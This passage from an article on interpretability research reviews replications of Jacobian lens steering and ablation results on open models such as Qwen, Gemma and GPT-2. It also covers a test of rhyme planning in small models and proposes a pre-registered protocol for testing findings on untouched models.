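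| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item a model is about to name | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| Division of the layers into distinct bands | Similar, but less clean |
| Multilingual prompts and typing errors | Reproduced |
| Word associations | Low scores, but Nanda counts it as a success |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept |
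| Poetry and arithmetic | Not reproduced |

Nanda considers the core claims replicated. The result for two-step questions shows why the recipe and the finding need separate tests. In Qwen, swapping the intermediate concept changed the answer, but swapping the answer itself was always at least as effective. The edit worked, but it did not reproduce the evidence for a second step of computation, which in Claude had come from the timing of the two swaps. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors are related anyway. He thinks the failures on poetry and arithmetic may be due to mistakes or a less capable model. These explanations are reasonable, but without a criterion set beforehand it is hard to say what result would have counted against the original claims.

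*JLence*, an individual's reproduction on Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with up to nine billion parameters, shows how much a control can matter. Swapping France for China changed the capital, language, continent and currency that the models gave for France. The author then applied the same swap to a question about Germany, where the answer should not have changed. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probability of "Beijing" stayed at about 0.005, but in Qwen2.5-1.5B the probability of "Berlin" fell from 0.48 to 0.008. The swap had the strongest effect on the questions about France in Gemma-2-9B, but that model also gave "Beijing" a probability of 0.72 as the capital of Germany. The edit there seems to have replaced European countries in general, and without the control Gemma-2-9B would have looked like the best replication of the three.

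*JLence* didn't reproduce the finding that lens directions matter for some tasks and not others. Swapping Spanish for French in Gemma-2-9B changed both the answer about the language and the language of the continuation, whereas Sonnet 4.5 had continued in Spanish. The evidence from ablation is less clear. Removing 40 lens directions lowered scores by 35.6 per cent on multi-step reasoning and 17.4 per cent on simpler tasks, while removing 40 random directions lowered them by 31.8 and 42.9 per cent. *JLence* concludes that the lens directions are not special, since both removals damaged reasoning about equally. But only the lens removal hurt reasoning more than the simpler tasks, as the original finding predicts. *JLence* also removed the same directions on every prompt, whereas Gurnee and colleagues removed the ones most active at each position.

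In an informal test on GPT-2, the Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's top next token at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2-Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2-Medium. A coding error seems unlikely, because setting the average Jacobian to the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the derivatives matched finite differences. More training text didn't help. Ignoring the first tokens of each text improved results at the early layers up to twentyfold, but not enough to match the logit lens.

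This is weaker evidence against the lens than it appears. In Claude, too, the lens was mostly worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token, yet its vectors worked well for editing. Its poor predictions of words up to five tokens later in GPT-2 are more relevant, because the lens averages over effects on later positions. But the GPT-2 test included no interventions and no intermediate concepts that the model doesn't output, so it can't show whether the vectors would steer GPT-2.

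The same test produced one misleading success. When the experimenter kept only the largest 1 per cent of the lens's entries, the trimmed lens beat the logit lens at seven of the 11 layers. It did so by listing commas, spaces and other common tokens, with only nine different top tokens across 60 prompts. A recipe can therefore pass a test on a new model for reasons unrelated to the prompts.

Size may explain part of the uneven record. In *JLence*, the logit lens matched the model's prediction at least as often as the Jacobian lens in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but less often in the 7B model. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the Jacobian lens favours coherent features, roughly those whose effects persist through the layers and are consistent across positions. If smaller models use a concept less consistently, its effects would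 partly cancel in the lens's average, which could explain the difference. This link to model size is a guess, and the comparisons also differ in model family, training text and implementation.

The dispute over layers is harder to settle. axrlab's *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory* reports the writer Erik Hoel's objection that open models show no clear division into three bands of layers, even with Anthropic's own code. Nanda saw four or five overlapping bands in Qwen. Lens vectors can be useful without a clean division, so the objection mainly concerns the scientific claim about how the layers are organised.

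### Rhyme planning in small open models

A replication can also reproduce an intervention's effect without supporting the proposed mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline, before the model had written any of the next line. Suppressing them and injecting a feature for "green" changed the final word, but only when the edit was made at that newline. In 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time.

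In September 2026, Jacopin tested this in *Planning or Improvisation?* on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. He used public cross-layer transcoders, in seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. He split the finding into three claims: the edit works at only one position, that position is the newline, and features for the planned word are active there.

In each combination, the edit raised the probability of the injected word at one position and had almost no effect elsewhere. The plotted response has a single sharp peak, like the original, but in a different place. In a wider set of 444 pairs of a prompt and an injected feature, 247 showed a detectable effect, and all 247 peaked at the last token of the prompt, just before the rhyming word. The newline had no effect on the rhyme.

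Random directions produced the same kind of peak. Most random features raised their own top token at the last position, though to much lower probabilities. An edit there affects the next token most directly, so the location of the peak shows where any such edit is effective, not where the model decides on a rhyme. The selected features were also inactive at that position, so suppressing them only added a negative multiple of their directions.

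These prompts ended just before the rhyme, which left the model nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore repeated the test with prompts that ended at the newline, so the model had to write the whole line. In Gemma-2-2B, the injected word became the first word in 703 of 720 lines. The number of lines that ended in the injected rhyme rose from 21 to 38, but some of these lines just repeated the injected word. Among lines that didn't contain the injected word, the number that ended in the rhyme fell from 17 to none.

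Features chosen by their decoder vectors are likely to make the model write a word immediately, so this selection might miss a plan. To rule this out without using a dictionary, Jacopin replaced the entire stream vector at the newline, at every layer, with the one from a poem that differed only in the last word of its third line. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines with the edit and 4 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. The test could have detected a rate of 1.4 per cent, far below the 70 per cent reported for Claude.

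The negative result is convincing for Gemma-2-2B, the only model that rhymed well enough for this last test. It doesn't refute the original finding, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably far larger, and other researchers report that planning is stronger in larger models. Jacopin describes the result as a limit on where the finding applies.

The results also depended heavily on choices that anyone replicating the work has to make. The best steering strength ranged from 1 to 25, and the original report doesn't specify one. In one Qwen3 model, injecting a different feature raised the largest effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline probability. Even then, the injected word's probability reached only 0.009, so reporting the ratio without the absolute probability would be misleading.

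### A protocol for an untouched model

An untouched model is one that nobody has used to choose the test's directions, prompts or thresholds. The procedure below is for a dictionary that has already passed the test on its development model.

1. State which of the three claims the test concerns, and write down the result that would count as failure.
2. Freeze the concepts, the output, the kind of edit, the test prompts and the controls. Choose the layer by a rule, such as a fixed fraction of the model's depth.
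3. Freeze whatever the claim says will carry over. For vectors, this means the directions, the predicted gains and the text for fitting any map. For a recipe, it means all training settings and the rule for selecting features. For a finding, it means the experiment that separates it from rival explanations.
4. Check on separate prompts that the new model can do the task, and calculate the smallest effect that the test can detect.
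5. Recalibrate on those separate prompts, within limits set in advance.
6. Run the edits once on the test prompts, and report the results with and without recalibration.

Some recalibration is fair, because models differ in the length of their stream vectors and in how strongly their later layers respond. One can set the edit's length relative to the stream and rescale all predicted effects by a single factor. With $p_i$ the predicted and $m_i$ the measured effects on the calibration prompts, the best-fitting factor is

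$$s = \frac{\sum_i p_i m_i}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

For the three invented gains above, this gives $0.15/0.30 = 0.5$, which corrects all of them exactly. Fitting a separate factor for each feature would amount to measuring new gains, so the test would no longer show that the old ones carried over. The same applies to reversing signs, replacing features that don't work, or choosing the layer with the best result on the test prompts.

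| Claim | Failure | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| The same vectors work | They do no better than controls of equal length, or the rescaled predictions are no more accurate than predicting zero | Vectors built in the new model don't work either |
| The same recipe works | The new dictionary misses the thresholds that the original one met | Basic checks show a fault in the implementation |
| The same finding recurs | The deciding experiment favours a rival explanation, even if the edit changes the output | The model can't do the task, or the test is too small to detect the original effect |

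Under these rules, the patching test of rhyme planning counts as a failure to find the mechanism in Gemma-2-2B. Llama-3.2-1B rarely rhymed on the prompts this test needs, so its result would be inconclusive. Nanda's results on poetry and arithmetic could be either failures or inconclusive, depending on whether Qwen could do those tasks without writing out the steps.

If researchers change the recipe after seeing its results on an untouched model, that model has become part of development, and the revised recipe needs a new one. Setting aside several models at the start, preferably from different families, is therefore worthwhile, since the Germany control passed in one of the three models and failed in the other two.
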